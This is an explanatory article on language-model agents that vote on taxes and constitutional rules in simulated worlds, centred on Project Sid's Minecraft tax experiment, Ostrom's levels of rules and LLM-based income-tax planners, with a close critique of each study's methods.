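# Voting, taxation and constitutional rule-making among language-model agents in simulated worlds

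## How a society of language-model agents makes and lives under rules

A simulated society of language-model agents is a computer program in which several artificial characters interact in a shared virtual world, and a large language model chooses what each of them says and does. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes a text and continues it. Since 2024, researchers have let some of these societies govern themselves. The agents propose rules on taxes, fishing or expulsion, argue about them and vote, and then live under the winning rule. Ahn, Becker, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Project Sid*, held a vote on taxes among agents in the video game Minecraft. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran towns of ten agents for fifteen days each. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026),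 five agents manage a fishery.

One motive for this work is the difficulty of supervising AI agents. Companies want to run them continuously and in large numbers, and Akkil and colleagues argue that people cannot review every action without losing the speed that makes the agents worth running. They list self-government by the agents as one possible substitute for human review, and call it plausible but untested over long periods.

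### What an agent is

An *agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop and gives a persona, a memory and a set of actions it can take in a simulated world.

At each turn in Emergence World, the program first assembles a *prompt*, the text the model receives before it answers. Some blocks of the prompt are identical for all ten agents. The program fills in the rest from a database: the hour and the weather, who is standing nearby, and the agent's profession, personality, friendships, quarrels, stored memories, energy and balance of credits. The model answers with a tool call, which is a named action plus the details it needs, such as going to the library or voting yes on a particular proposal. The program discards any closing remarks the model adds, carries out the call, updates the database and starts again.

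An agent's memory in this system consists of an automatic log of events, diaries that the agent writes for itself, and labels for its relations with each other agent. The persona is a paragraph or so about the agent's role, and it can affect politics considerably. The role description for Emergence World's "resource strategist" includes an instruction to push proposals for taxes, bounties and redistribution, so a tax proposal from that agent is weak evidence that the town's circumstances called for one.

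The *simulator* is the part of the program that stores the facts of the world, such as where everybody is, who owns what and which proposals have passed. What an agent says can differ from these facts. In an example from *Project Sid*, somebody asks an agent what it is eating, and it answers "a bagel" although it is eating nothing. The answer enters its later prompts, and the agent stops looking for food. In another example, an agent uses separate model calls for talking and acting. It replies "Sure thing!" to a request for a pickaxe, then goes exploring instead. An agent might likewise promise to pay a tax and then fail to pay it, without having changed its mind.

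### The path of one law

A hypothetical village has ten agents with 50 coins each, a common chest, and a half-built flood wall that the chest is meant to fund. The village starts with no tax.

On the third day, the program sends each of the ten agents an extra prompt with the current laws, the agent's recent memories and a question about what it would change. The language model writes each agent's opinion in a separate call, and six of the ten mention the wall. An ordinary script then saves the opinions to a file.

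The designer has added a clerk, another call to a language model, to read the file and turn the ten loose opinions into proposals for a vote. The clerk writes: "Every fifth day, each resident shall put 10% of their coins in the chest." This role carries some power over the ballot, because if four villagers asked for 5% and the clerk wrote only 10%, then 5% is not on the ballot. *Project Sid* uses a clerk like this, whereas in Emergence World any agent at the town hall can submit its own proposal.

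The next step is *ratification*, the vote that turns a proposal into a rule. The program sends the draft to all ten agents, and each model call returns yes, no or abstain. Six agents vote yes, three vote no and one abstains. The designer has already decided who can vote, the order in which proposals appear, and whether the agents may talk before voting.

A few lines of code can count the votes. If a proposal needs a simple majority of votes cast, six out of nine is enough and the levy passes. Under the starting constitution of Emergence World, a proposal needs a yes from at least 70% of all agents, so the same six votes would not be enough. *Project Sid* used a language model instead of code for the final step. The model received the election results and had to return the text of the amendments that passed.

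The levy still has no effect until it is in the *constitution*, the society's written rules. In the village, a model call rewrites the document to include the new sentence. Emergence World uses the Town Hall Administrator for this, a system agent that residents cannot see. It carries out whatever passes, even the removal of an agent.

To get the new constitution to the villagers, the program pastes it into every prompt from the next turn on. A designer could instead leave it somewhere for agents to look up. The prompts in Emergence World direct agents to the town hall for the full constitution, so an agent that never goes there could break an article without having read it.

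On the fifth day the program reminds the agents that the levy is due. Eight agents deposit 5 coins each. The baker's model call returns a deposit of 2 coins, the ferryman's returns a walk to the river, and the simulator carries out both actions. The chest has received 42 of the 50 coins due. *Compliance*, the match between what a rule requires and what agents do when they could do otherwise, is 84% by coins and 80% by agents who paid in full.

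### Text rules and executable rules

The village levy is a *text rule*: agents read it, but the simulator does not enforce it. The designer could have put the same levy into the simulator, roughly like this:

```
every fifth day:
    for each agent:
        levy = 0.10 * agent.coins
        agent.coins = agent.coins - levy
        chest = chest + levy
```

That is an *executable rule*, one that the simulator's own code carries out whatever the agents want. The code takes 5 coins from the ferryman's purse even if he is at the river or objects to the tax. The chest now receives all 50 coins, but this total doesn't measure obedience, because the agents had no chance to disobey.

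Emergence World has some rules that the software enforces and others that are only stated in words. Agents can vote only at the town hall, and the software blocks any attempt to vote elsewhere, whatever the agent argues. Theft is described as a criminal act in the description of the stealing tool, but the tool still works and takes up to 10 credits from the victim. Akkil and colleagues call an instruction in a prompt a "soft constraint" because it depends on the model's training and can fail under long pressure or manipulation. They recommend software barriers for dangerous actions. This is sound safety advice, but it limits the study of law among agents, because agents can't commit crimes or choose to obey the law if the software blocks every forbidden act.

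Agents can also write executable rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, they draft laws as short Python programs. The system tests each draft in a sandbox, where faulty code does no harm, and reports the result to the agents. They then vote on the valid drafts. The laws that pass keep running in later rounds, so even agents that voted against them cannot ignore them.

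A village can also combine written rules with code. Suppose it keeps its levy as text and adds code that fines non-payers 8 coins. Agents can still choose not to pay, but refusing costs more than the 5 coins due. Even under the fully automatic levy, an agent can avoid payment without breaking any rule by spending its coins on day four, so that it owes nothing on day five.

### Rules about rules

The levy depends on other rules, such as the rule that a simple majority is enough and the rule that villagers can vote but the clerk cannot. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, helped develop a vocabulary for these layers of rules. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) separates three levels. *Operational rules* govern daily conduct, including when and how people may draw on the resource, who watches whom,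 and what the penalties are. *Collective-choice rules* govern how people make the operational rules. *Constitutional-choice rules* determine who may take part and how people make the collective-choice rules. In the village, the 10% levy is operational, the majority vote is collective-choice, and any rule about who may change the majority requirement is constitutional.

Polski and Ostrom, in *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design*, originally a 1999 working paper, illustrate the levels with American banks. Opening branches in another state is an operational matter. For a long time a bank could study and lobby for interstate branches but could not decide to open them itself, because collective-choice rules reserved that decision to legislatures. Federal law deferred to the states until a 1994 act. Constitutional rules determined who could change this for the whole country.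 Congress can impose rules on all the states if it respects their constitutional rights, whereas one state cannot legislate for another.

Ostrom adds that people change the rules at one level within a deeper set that stays fixed for the time being, and that deeper rules are usually harder to change. She compares this to computer languages stacked on top of one another, with the natural resource as the hardware. In a simulated world the comparison is almost literal, except that the "hardware" is also code that somebody wrote. If the villagers vote to raise the threshold for passing a proposal to two thirds, the text of their constitution changes, but the counting script still applies a simple majority until someone edits it. An experiment in which agents choose a tax rate under a ready-made voting rule can therefore show something about collective choice, but very little about whether agents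 could devise a voting rule. People with no authority over their own rules live in what Ostrom calls a "single-tier world", where they can only choose strategies within limits that others have set.

Ostrom also counts something as a working rule only if people actually use, monitor and enforce it. Most of those affected must know the rule and expect others to watch for and punish breaches. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, likewise separates rules on paper from rules in use. Ostrom would call the village levy a formal law, because everyone has read it but nobody is watching the chest. Whether it becomes a working rule depends on what the villagers do about the ferryman.

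In the game *Nomic*, which the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982, changing the rules is a move, and players can change even the rules that govern rule changes. Play starts with 29 rules. On each turn a player proposes one rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player then throws a die for points. Sixteen of the rules are labelled "immutable", but a unanimous vote can convert any of them into an ordinary rule that players can then amend. Rule 203 at first requires a unanimous vote for every change. If the players have not amended it by the end of the second round, it automatically changes to require only a simple majority.

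Players can also amend Rule 101, which requires them to obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber that this one rule belonged outside the game, where no player could change it. Suber thought this missed the point, because he had included the rule precisely so that players could change it. In his view, they "deserve what they get" if they repeal it.

In agent societies, the simulator is the untouchable shell that Suber's correspondent wanted. This can cause the trouble Suber foresaw when he warned that players who hand the bookkeeping to a program may, without noticing, also give it decisions that belong to them. The levy code above contains such a decision. At ten per cent, an agent with 7 coins owes 0.7 of a coin, and the code splits the coin. The text that the villagers approved does not specify whether to split, round up or let the agent off, so the programmer made that legal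 decision for them.

### Two problems that rules are meant to solve

The flood wall is a *public good*. One villager's protection takes nothing away from another's, and the village cannot easily leave anyone out. This creates the free-rider problem, because each villager does best if the others pay. Economists study the problem with the public goods game. In one version, ten players get 10 coins each and put any amount into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all ten. Each player ends with 20 coins if everyone puts in everything, and with 10 if nobody puts in anything. But a coin in the pot returns only 2/10 of a coin to the player who gave it, so each player earns more by holding back, whatever the rest do. When nine give everything and one gives nothing, the nine end with 18 coins each and the free rider with 28. In general, with *n* players and a pot that the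 experimenter multiplies by *r*, private and common gain conflict whenever *r* is greater than 1 and smaller than *n*.

A fishery poses a *shared-resource dilemma*. It is again hard to keep people out, but here each fish that one person catches is gone for everyone else. For example, a lake might hold at most 100 fish, with the fish left in the evening doubling overnight up to that limit. If ten agents take 5 each per day, 50 remain and the lake refills overnight, so they can fish this way indefinitely. If they take 6 each, the lake starts the second day with 80 fish and the third with 40, and they empty it that day. Each agent has then caught 16 fish, compared with 15 at the slower rate, but by the end of the fourth day the slower rate would have given each of them 20. The lake empties just as fast if one agent takes 15 a day while the other nine take 5.

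Both problems assume players who care about coins and fish. A language-model agent has no appetite, and any stake it has comes from its prompt and from what the simulator does to agents that run short of resources. In Emergence World, agents constantly lose energy, spend credits to recharge, and die when their energy reaches zero. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their own agents lack robust drives such as survival or curiosity. They also point out that the models learned from human writing, which is full of descriptions of democracies and currencies, so a simulation cannot show such institutions arising from nothing.

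### What to ask of an experiment

Any vote needs *voting machinery*: an agenda, a ballot, a threshold, a count, enactment and enforcement. In the imaginary village, the designer supplied nearly all of this, and the agents contributed opinions, votes and coins. How much of the machinery did the agents in a real experiment build themselves?

*Constituents* are the ordinary agents that vote and are subject to the result. Their votes may depend on a proposal's merits, its place on the ballot, or pressure from *influencers*, agents whose personas instruct them to push the others towards one position.

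Obedience after a vote is meaningful only if agents could have disobeyed. Interpreting the village's 84% also requires knowing how much the same agents would have put in the chest if the levy had failed, or if the designer had announced it without a vote.

Whether an outcome shows governance at all is the hardest thing to establish. The eight agents who paid in full had just received a prompt that stated the levy and reminded them it was due. They may have paid because the village had made a law, or their payment may have been *prompt-following*, which is behaviour that an instruction or cue in the prompt can explain without a working institution. Both explanations predict the same deposits here, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to find a situation in which their predictions differ.

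## A vote on the tax rate in Minecraft

In October 2024 the startup Altera published *Project Sid*, a paper that includes an early experiment in which language-model agents voted on a tax law and then lived under it. The paper also covers friendships, jobs and a parody religion among as many as a thousand agents. The tax experiment has only 29 agents, with a 20% tax and runs of twenty minutes.

The researchers wanted to know whether agents obey a law and whether they change it when opinion shifts. They wrote the first law and the voting procedure themselves. They thought real long-term progress would require agents to develop their own rules and turn them into laws, and they saw a ready-made legal system as a step toward this.

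### The village and its tax

Players in Minecraft dig up materials, craft tools from them and carry everything in an inventory. Twenty-five of the agents are constituents, who vote and owe tax. One of them, Builder_Axel, starts with 60 items: 30 blocks of stone, 20 planks and 10 logs. His persona is four sentences about building and trading that don't mention taxes or politics. The starting constitution sets the tax at 20% of an agent's inventory, so Axel owes 12 items at the first levy.

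Three more agents are influencers, and in each run all three are on the same side. Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, is a warrior and community leader. His persona includes the belief that 20% is "incredibly high" and that the rate should be around 5–10%. It also includes instructions to approach other agents and explain the benefits of lower taxes in some depth. Lira, a miner on the pro-tax side, wants a rate of at least 25% and stricter enforcement, and thinks not paying is extremely selfish.

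The last agent is the election manager. It starts about 800 blocks from the village and is instructed not to take any actions. It does its work through calls to a language model that are separate from the village's activity.

At tax time the program signals the agents to put items in a community chest within 20 seconds. The rule exists only as text, so an agent that doesn't contribute faces no penalty. The researchers left out guards and police because agents that enforce the law would have been harder to build. They also don't describe any spending from the chest, so the agents have no public benefit to weigh against the items they give up.

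Each agent runs on PIANO, Altera's design in which about ten modules run at the same time. Some are language-model calls with different prompts, such as one for talking and one for judging what other agents feel. A central module, the cognitive controller, receives a filtered summary of information from the modules and makes the high-level decisions that guide speech and action. One of the experiment's control conditions removes several of these modules.

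### From opinions to a new constitution

Each run lasts 1,200 seconds. Taxes are levied every 120 seconds, five times before the constitution changes and five times after, and the political process takes place at the same time.

| Time in seconds | Politics | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 120 and 240 | Influencers and constituents talk freely | First and second levies |
| 300 | Constituents and influencers give feedback on the constitution | |
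| 360 | A language model drafts amendments | Third levy |
| 420 | Constituents vote | |
| 480 | Tally and rewriting are complete | Fourth levy |
| 600 | All agents receive the new text | Fifth levy |
| 720 to 1,200 | | Five levies under the new text |

*Project Sid* includes the prompts for each political step, which make it possible to see how much of the process the agents controlled.

The feedback prompt contains the agent's persona, its recent notes, its goal and the constitution. These are followed by a request for the agent's thoughts in light of its experiences, its motivations and its "conversational exchanges with the other members of the community", and then by questions including "What should change?" and "What do you think limits you?" These questions are leading, because an agent content with the 20% tax must still answer a question about what should change. The prompt also directs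 the agent's attention to what its neighbours have been telling it.

GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, then drafts the ballot. It is instructed to read the feedback and write "a few amendments" that reflect all the opinions in it. The prompt doesn't specify how many agents must hold an opinion for it to become an amendment, or how to handle conflicting opinions. If two agents want a 10% tax and twenty want 20%, a literal reading of "all" would put 10% on the ballot too.

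The constituents vote yes, no or abstain on each amendment, again through GPT-4o. The voting prompt includes an instruction to look at the proposals and "vote for them", which could be clumsy wording for "vote on them" or could nudge the model towards yes. The constituents return a list of votes without reasons. Since they judge each amendment separately, a village could pass both a 5% rate and a 10% rate.

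The smaller GPT-4o-mini picks out the winning amendments. Its prompt includes the line "Yes means it passed, no means it did not." This suggests that a script had already reduced the 25 votes on each amendment to a single yes or no, but the researchers do not give the threshold. The final prompt calls GPT-4o a "legislator agent" and instructs it to rewrite the constitution to match the vote. It also asks for changes that are logical, coherent and about as long as the existing laws, which leaves the model to settle any conflict between amendments.

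So language models outside the village draft the ballot, identify the winning proposals and write the law, while the constituents give their opinions and vote. In the terms of the previous section, the constituents take part in a collective choice about an operational rule, and the designer has fixed all the higher-level rules.

### What the agents paid

Before the change, constituents deposited about 20% of their inventories on average, as the constitution required. In the anti-tax run that the researchers describe in detail, the new constitution cut the rate to 5–10%, and the average payment dropped to 9%. Payments rose in the pro-tax runs.

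A percentage tax takes a share of whatever is left, so repeated levies compound. An agent that gathers nothing new keeps (1 − *t*)⁵ of its inventory after five levies at rate *t*, which is 33% at a 20% rate and 62% at a 9% rate. At 20%, Axel's 60 items would shrink to about 20 by the halfway point. Five more levies would then leave him with 6 items if the rate stayed at 20%, or 12 if it fell to 9%. In the game, constituents gather materials between levies, so these figures show only the effect of the tax and don't predict final inventories.

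The fourth and fifth levies came after the vote but before the agents received the new text. If constituents had switched from 20% to 9% as soon as they voted, the average over the first five levies would have been 15.6%. The reported average was roughly 20%, so it seems that agents kept paying the old rate until the document changed, although most of them had presumably just voted to replace it.

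The researchers compared the main condition with two controls. In the first, the constitution stayed the same whatever amendments the process produced. In the second, the constitution could change, but the agents ran on a reduced version of PIANO with only skill execution, memory and the cognitive controller. The researchers ran each of the three conditions four times with pro-tax influencers and four times with anti-tax influencers, for a total of 24 runs.

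| Condition | With anti-tax influencers | With pro-tax influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Full agents, constitution can change | Payment falls | Payment rises |
| Full agents, frozen constitution | No change | No change |
| Stripped-down agents, constitution can change | Payment rises | Payment rises |

Four runs are few for a system this variable. The 25 constituents in each run aren't 25 independent tests, because they talk to one another and live under the same constitution. If the drafting model writes one odd amendment, it affects all of them. In *'Digital humans' in a virtual world* (2025), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell asked Robert Yang, Altera's co-founder and chief executive, whether a large simulation would turn out differently on a second run from the same starting point. Yang replied that it was "pretty different".

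### What the frozen constitution rules out

The frozen constitution is the best control in the experiment, and payments under it held steady. If agents with a changed constitution had paid less in the second half only because they had grown poorer, wandered further from the chest, or lost track of the tax, payments should have fallen under the frozen constitution too.

The result with the constitution frozen also counts against direct persuasion as the cause of the change in payments. Thorin and his allies had twenty minutes to talk to the constituents, who could have responded by quietly depositing less, and Lira could have shamed them into depositing more. Neither happened to a noticeable degree. Payments changed only when the constitution shown to the agents changed, which fits the steady 20% at the two levies after the vote.

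This modest result is reasonably good evidence that the agents adjusted their behaviour to the wording of a written rule, including one that changed halfway through the run. These 2024 agents were often mistaken in other ways about what was happening in the simulation, yet to pay the tax they had to find the chest, work out a share of their inventory and deposit it within 20 seconds.

The control doesn't show whether the vote itself mattered. The agents might have paid 9% just as readily if the researchers had written "5–10%" into the constitution themselves. Testing this would require a run with an imposed tax cut, which the experiment didn't include.

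### Did the influencers persuade anyone?

*Project Sid* describes a longer causal chain, in which influencers talk to constituents and shift their opinions, the constituents give feedback and vote accordingly, and the constitution changes to match. The paper concludes that influencers "heavily shaped" both the feedback and the votes.

The influencers clearly had some effect, because the main conditions differed only in which side the three of them were on, and payments moved in opposite directions. But an influencer's persona could also affect the constitution much more directly, without changing anyone's mind.

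At 300 seconds the influencers submit feedback too. Thorin's persona contains the figure 5–10%, so his feedback very probably does too. The drafting model is told to reflect every opinion, so it writes an amendment for 5–10%. The constituents then see a sensible-looking proposal and vote yes. In a pro-tax run, Lira's 25% could get into an amendment the same way. If GPT-4o tends to approve reasonable amendments, three influencers could move the tax rate in either direction without first convincing any constituents.

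In the anti-tax run that the researchers describe, the constitution ended up with exactly the tax range given in Thorin's persona. If the villagers had come to dislike the tax through their own discussions, they could have settled on 15%, 12%, or an exemption for builders. The match suggests that the figure came from the prompt, however it reached the constitution.

The influencers also had little time for persuasion, with only 300 seconds before the feedback step. If they had divided the constituents among themselves, each would have had about eight agents to win over and 36 seconds per agent, including the walk. They could speak to several at once, and the agents did gather at the chest for the levies at 120 and 240 seconds, so persuading them was not impossible. Three influencers among 28 village agents would be a small committed minority, but a minority that also gets its own words to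 the drafter has an advantage unrelated to its size.

The runs with stripped-down agents provide some evidence that the short route is not enough. Their influencers presumably still had personas with tax rates in them, and the feedback step was still there. If the short route were enough, anti-tax influencers should have lowered the tax in those runs too, but it rose. The researchers infer that influence needs the missing modules to spread among constituents, which would mean that conversations between villagers do affect the tax rate.

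That inference is plausible, but this control removed the social, goal and grounding modules together. Grounding modules keep an agent's beliefs in line with the game. The loss of any of the three could explain the result, and it could have affected the influencers' feedback, the votes or the payments. The researchers do not give the amended constitutions from these runs, so it is unclear whether the agents without these modules obeyed a higher rate or paid more than a lower rate required.

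Rounding might be enough to explain the rise. Agents can deposit only whole items. An agent with 4 items owes 0.8 of an item at a 20% rate, and if it deposits one, it has paid 25%. Less capable agents probably gather less, so their inventories shrink as the levies go on, and the percentage they pay would then creep upwards in both pro-tax and anti-tax runs. The paper neither confirms this nor rules it out.

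No run had constituents without influencers, so it is unknown what the village would have done about a 20% tax without them. GPT-4o might favour tax cuts when a prompt asks what limits it, in which case only Lira influenced the result. The reverse could also be true. It would also have helped to include a run in which influencers talk but submit no feedback, and one in which they submit feedback but cannot talk to constituents. The vote counts for each amendment would be useful too, since 25 votes to nil on every amendment would suggest that the model approves whatever is proposed, while a split that matched who had talked to whom would suggest persuasion.

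### Why the constituents paid

On a first reading, the constituents seem law-abiding. They could have kept everything without being fined, and in half the runs influencers were telling them that the tax was too high.

Yang told Mitchell that one of his favourite examples was agents that voted to change their constitution and then followed it. He gave a simpler explanation for this, the language model's common sense: "if there's a law, I should follow it." He added that Altera had put the influencers in and that "we essentially prompt them to be pro-social". According to Yang, simply telling an agent that it is a human already does much to make it pro-social, because the model then acts like one, and humans are pretty social.

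On this account, the agents were inclined to obey from the start. Each constituent runs on a model trained on human writing and receives a prompt that encourages cooperation, a constitution that states a tax rate, and a signal when it is time to deposit, so it would be surprising if many refused. Payment under these conditions shows that the agents could follow a written instruction through a fairly long series of steps. It is little evidence of whether they regarded the rule as theirs or would have kept to it under temptation. A 20% tax with no signal would have been a harder test, as would a signal with no tax law behind it.

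In several runs, a constituent with the job of guard chose to stand by the community chests while the others gathered resources, though the researchers had not given it the task of tax officer. This is closer to an institution, since it resembles the monitoring in Ostrom's account of working rules. But it also fits the agent's role as a guard, because the chests were the most valuable in the village. The researchers do not report whether the guard's presence affected what the others paid.

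The paper measures payment as the percentage of its inventory that an agent deposits, and this measure has limits. If it counts items equally, Axel can meet his first levy with 12 blocks of stone and keep all his wood, and a miner could pay in gravel and keep the diamonds. A low payment can also mean that an agent failed to reach the chest in time. An average of 20% could mean that half the village paid 40% and the other half paid nothing. The paper plots individual agents for one anti-tax and one pro-tax run, but it compares the conditions using averages.

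The researchers acknowledge that their agents could not originate democratic systems. They also report that the agents lacked vision and spatial reasoning, which made it hard for them to navigate or build together, and they describe their results as preliminary. The paper's introduction is slightly at odds with these caveats, since it lists the use of "legal systems" among the agents' achievements. The agents did use a legal system, but they had received it complete.

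### The Trump and Harris worlds

Project Sid was already known for a more colourful demonstration when the paper came out. The main account of it is CryptoSlate's *Entirely AI populated civilization develops priest-led cults in Minecraft*. Altera set up two parallel worlds, one under a leader modelled on Donald Trump and the other under a leader modelled on Kamala Harris, the candidates in that autumn's US presidential election. In each world, the agents could vote to amend their constitution, which was kept in a shared Google Docs file. Yang said in a launch video that the agents under the Trump-like leader passed laws to increase the number of police, while those under the Harris-like leader turned to criminal justice reform and removed the death penalty. He admitted that it looked silly, but called it "the first time we see agents can form a democracy and govern themselves."

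VIVE, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, retold the story on its company blog in September 2024, with the same two outcomes and no further detail about the method. In its own introduction to the project, Altera lists democracies among the subjects it had investigated, but gives no design or results for these two worlds, and the technical paper does not cover them. There is no public record of how many agents took part, what their prompts contained, how many times Altera ran each world or how the votes went.

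Without that information, the demonstration can't support Yang's description of it. A language model trained on news from the past decade associates Trump with policing and Harris with criminal justice, and the names alone could produce both sets of laws. Changing the leaders' names while keeping their instructions, or removing the instructions while keeping the names, would test this. The tax experiment was a clear improvement because it had a numerical outcome, controls and published prompts. It may also have borrowed from the demonstration, since in both cases Altera introduced a political position through a persona and then observed the laws moving towards it.

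Yang also told Mitchell about a different simulation, in which some agents reported to the mayor that villagers had gone missing. The mayor organised a search party and told his son, a recent convert to the parody religion. The son combined the search with a religious event and persuaded other agents to plant torches as a beacon for the lost. Yang called this "completely emergent", since Altera had only told one agent to spread its religion and another to run the town. That seems fair for the torches, which no prompt mentioned, but the roles of mayor and priest came from prompts, much as the election and the tax did in the voting experiment.

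### Since 2024

In early 2025 Yang told Mitchell that Altera would continue in the direction of Project Sid and planned to offer a town of AI agents on the game platform Roblox. But in August the investor Prosus (2025) announced that it had led a funding round for the company, by then renamed Fundamental Research Labs, and described the company as moving from simulations to real-world problem solving. Its products that year were a general assistant and an agent for Excel spreadsheets, according to Built In's *Fundamental Research Labs Secures $33M Series A for Developing AI Agents* (2025). Yang argued in BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* that specialist agents would be useful sooner than general ones.

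As of December 2026, neither Altera nor anyone else appears to have published a replication of the tax vote. The main documentation is still the 2024 paper, which Altera also placed in a public repository for *Project Sid*. Another group could rebuild much of the political process from the prompts in the paper's appendix. It would have to choose a voting threshold and write its own starting constitution, because the published figure contains only a simplified paraphrase of the original constitution.

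It would also work with far more capable agents. The agents of 2024 collected an average of 17 different items in their first half hour in Minecraft, and a group of 49 levelled off at about a third of the game's roughly 1,000 items after four hours. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents had no assigned roles and divided the work among themselves. They wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours, and the researchers never had to step in. If agents like these failed to reach a tax chest in 20 seconds, it would be much easier to interpret the failure as a refusal.

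The nearest thing to a successor is a run by the startup investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs, a company that builds environments for agents. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a Minecraft world in which 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol had one goal, to build a thriving civilization in three hours. They stripped almost all the trees near their starting point within 90 seconds, then spent much of the run in crowded shelters with little food. In response they set up a ration ledger, written rules, permits and appointed operators, and exchanged about 5,900 messages. Unlike in Altera's experiment, the rationing system grew out of a shortage that the agents had to deal with. However, this was a single run with no comparison condition, and the set-up still influenced the politics. The agents had a directory of everyone in the world, and Ada, the first name on the list, became their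 leader.

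## Income tax schedules set by a planner and by voting agents

The 20% inventory tax in the Minecraft village had no stated purpose, and an agent's work did not affect the rate. Economists treat income tax as a way to move money from richer to poorer people, but one that may lead people to earn less because they keep less of each extra dollar. Several groups have built this trade-off into simulated economies where an AI planner sets the rates, and a group at Princeton also let the taxpayers elect the planner.

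This work began before language-model agents. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained both the workers and the planner by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. The workers gathered materials, traded and built houses. The planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the baselines, including a tax based on economist Emmanuel Saez's formula. In the 2021 version, the product of equality and productivity was over 12% higher than under the Saez tax with four workers, and 8.6% higher with ten. With human participants, however, an AI-designed tax did about as well as the Saez tax on this trade-off.

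The highly skilled workers learned to shift income between periods to avoid tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that how the planner ranks against Saez depends on the measure of welfare and on workers responding only through the actions in the model. For example, workers can't emigrate to escape a high tax unless the model includes that action.

### The Saez formula

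An income tax usually has brackets, each with a *marginal rate* that applies only to the income inside it. Saez's formula gives the best rate for the top bracket:

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

- *t* is the marginal rate in the top bracket.
- *g* is the value to society of one more dollar in a top earner's hands, relative to a dollar of government revenue. At g = 0, top earners matter only as a source of revenue.
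- *a* measures how thin the top of the income distribution is. It equals the average top income divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the bracket's threshold.
- *e* is the elasticity of reported income, the percentage by which top incomes rise when the share of an extra dollar that earners keep rises by 1%.

Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, put the threshold for the top 1% of American taxpayers at about $400,000 and their average income at about $1.2 million. This makes *a* equal to 1.2 / (1.2 − 0.4) = 1.5. With g = 0 and a mid-range estimate of e = 0.25, the best rate is 1 / 1.375, or about 73%.

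The 72.7% top rate raises the most revenue because the gain and loss from a further one-point increase cancel out. The average top earner would owe another 1% of the $800,000 above the threshold, or $8,000. But the share kept from each extra dollar would fall from 27.3 to 26.3 cents, a drop of 3.7%, and reported income would fall by a quarter of that percentage, or about $11,000. The government would lose 72.7% of that $11,000, which is also about $8,000. Raising the rate increases revenue only when the rate is below about 73%.

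The best rate depends heavily on *e*. At *e* = 0.9, it is only 43%, close to the actual top rate in the United States when Diamond and Saez wrote.

### A hundred workers and a planner

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained workers and planner with language-model agents. Its main runs have 100 workers and use Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers drew each worker's fixed skill, meaning what it earns per hour, from a distribution fitted to the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. A language model wrote the workers' personas from US population statistics. The researchers sampled traits such as age and occupation separately, so the combinations only roughly match real people.

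At each step a worker chooses to work anywhere from 0 to 100 hours a week, and its income before tax is its skill multiplied by its hours. The prompt includes the worker's history and firm advice. If working less has just lowered the worker's *utility*, the score it is supposed to maximise, the advice is that its hours are too low and need to increase.

The planner acts once per tax year, which lasts 128 steps. Its prompt contains the distribution of incomes and utilities and the best tax schedule so far, and the planner can move the rate in each bracket up or down by at most 20 percentage points. The simulator then deducts the tax and shares the revenue equally among all workers. The length of the year matters because workers need about 120 steps to settle on new hours. With 8-step years, the planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare, compared with 90% with 128-step years.

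The simulation has two kinds of worker. "Isoelastic" workers weigh the value of their after-tax income against the burden of their hours. "Bounded" workers also lose utility whenever a language model judges from their persona that they are dissatisfied with the tax. The researchers set this penalty so that a mismatch of a single bracket halves a worker's utility.

### When nobody can evade

Code collects the tax automatically in these economies, so full payment doesn't show that workers chose to obey. A worker can still reduce its tax bill by working less.

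Kleiner (2025), in *Simulating Tax Policy*, a Princeton thesis by one of the co-authors of *LLM Economist*, uses a simple utility function that makes this response easy to calculate:

utility = income after tax and rebate − c × hours^δ

The constants *c* and *δ* determine how fast work becomes a burden. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and would choose to work 40 hours if there were no tax. Under a 25% tax, the worker would choose 30 hours and pay $150 if δ = 2, but would choose about 37 hours and pay $186 if δ = 5. For a worker who maximises this function, the elasticity *e* is 1 / (δ − 1), which is 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The choice of *δ* therefore largely determines how high the best tax will be.

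Real top earners can also respond to taxes through avoidance. Diamond and Saez describe large, quick responses of this kind, such as a surge in executives cashing in stock options before a rate rise in 1993. They knew of no compelling study that showed top earners making substantial changes to their real economic activity. The simulations therefore leave out tax avoidance, which has the best evidence, and keep changes in real activity, for which the evidence is much weaker, at least among the rich.

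It is also unclear how strongly language-model agents respond to money. *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) found a sensible pattern among 20 simulated households, in which poorer ones mostly chose to work a lot and consume little, and richer ones did the reverse. But *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) gave a cash grant to 20 of the 100 agents in a simulated Nepalese town, and after almost two simulated weeks the recipients still held 96.7% of it, whereas human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. Replacing the language model changed every outcome measured in the town study, so an estimate of how agents respond to tax may apply only to the model tested.

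### Did the planner beat Saez?

In Karten and colleagues' results, the schedule they call Saez performed better than the planner's, although their abstract claims that the planner improves on Saez's solution. With bounded workers and the seven US federal brackets, the Saez schedule raised welfare 114% above the level under actual US rates, while the planner's raised it 93%. The Saez schedule also did better with isoelastic workers and three brackets.

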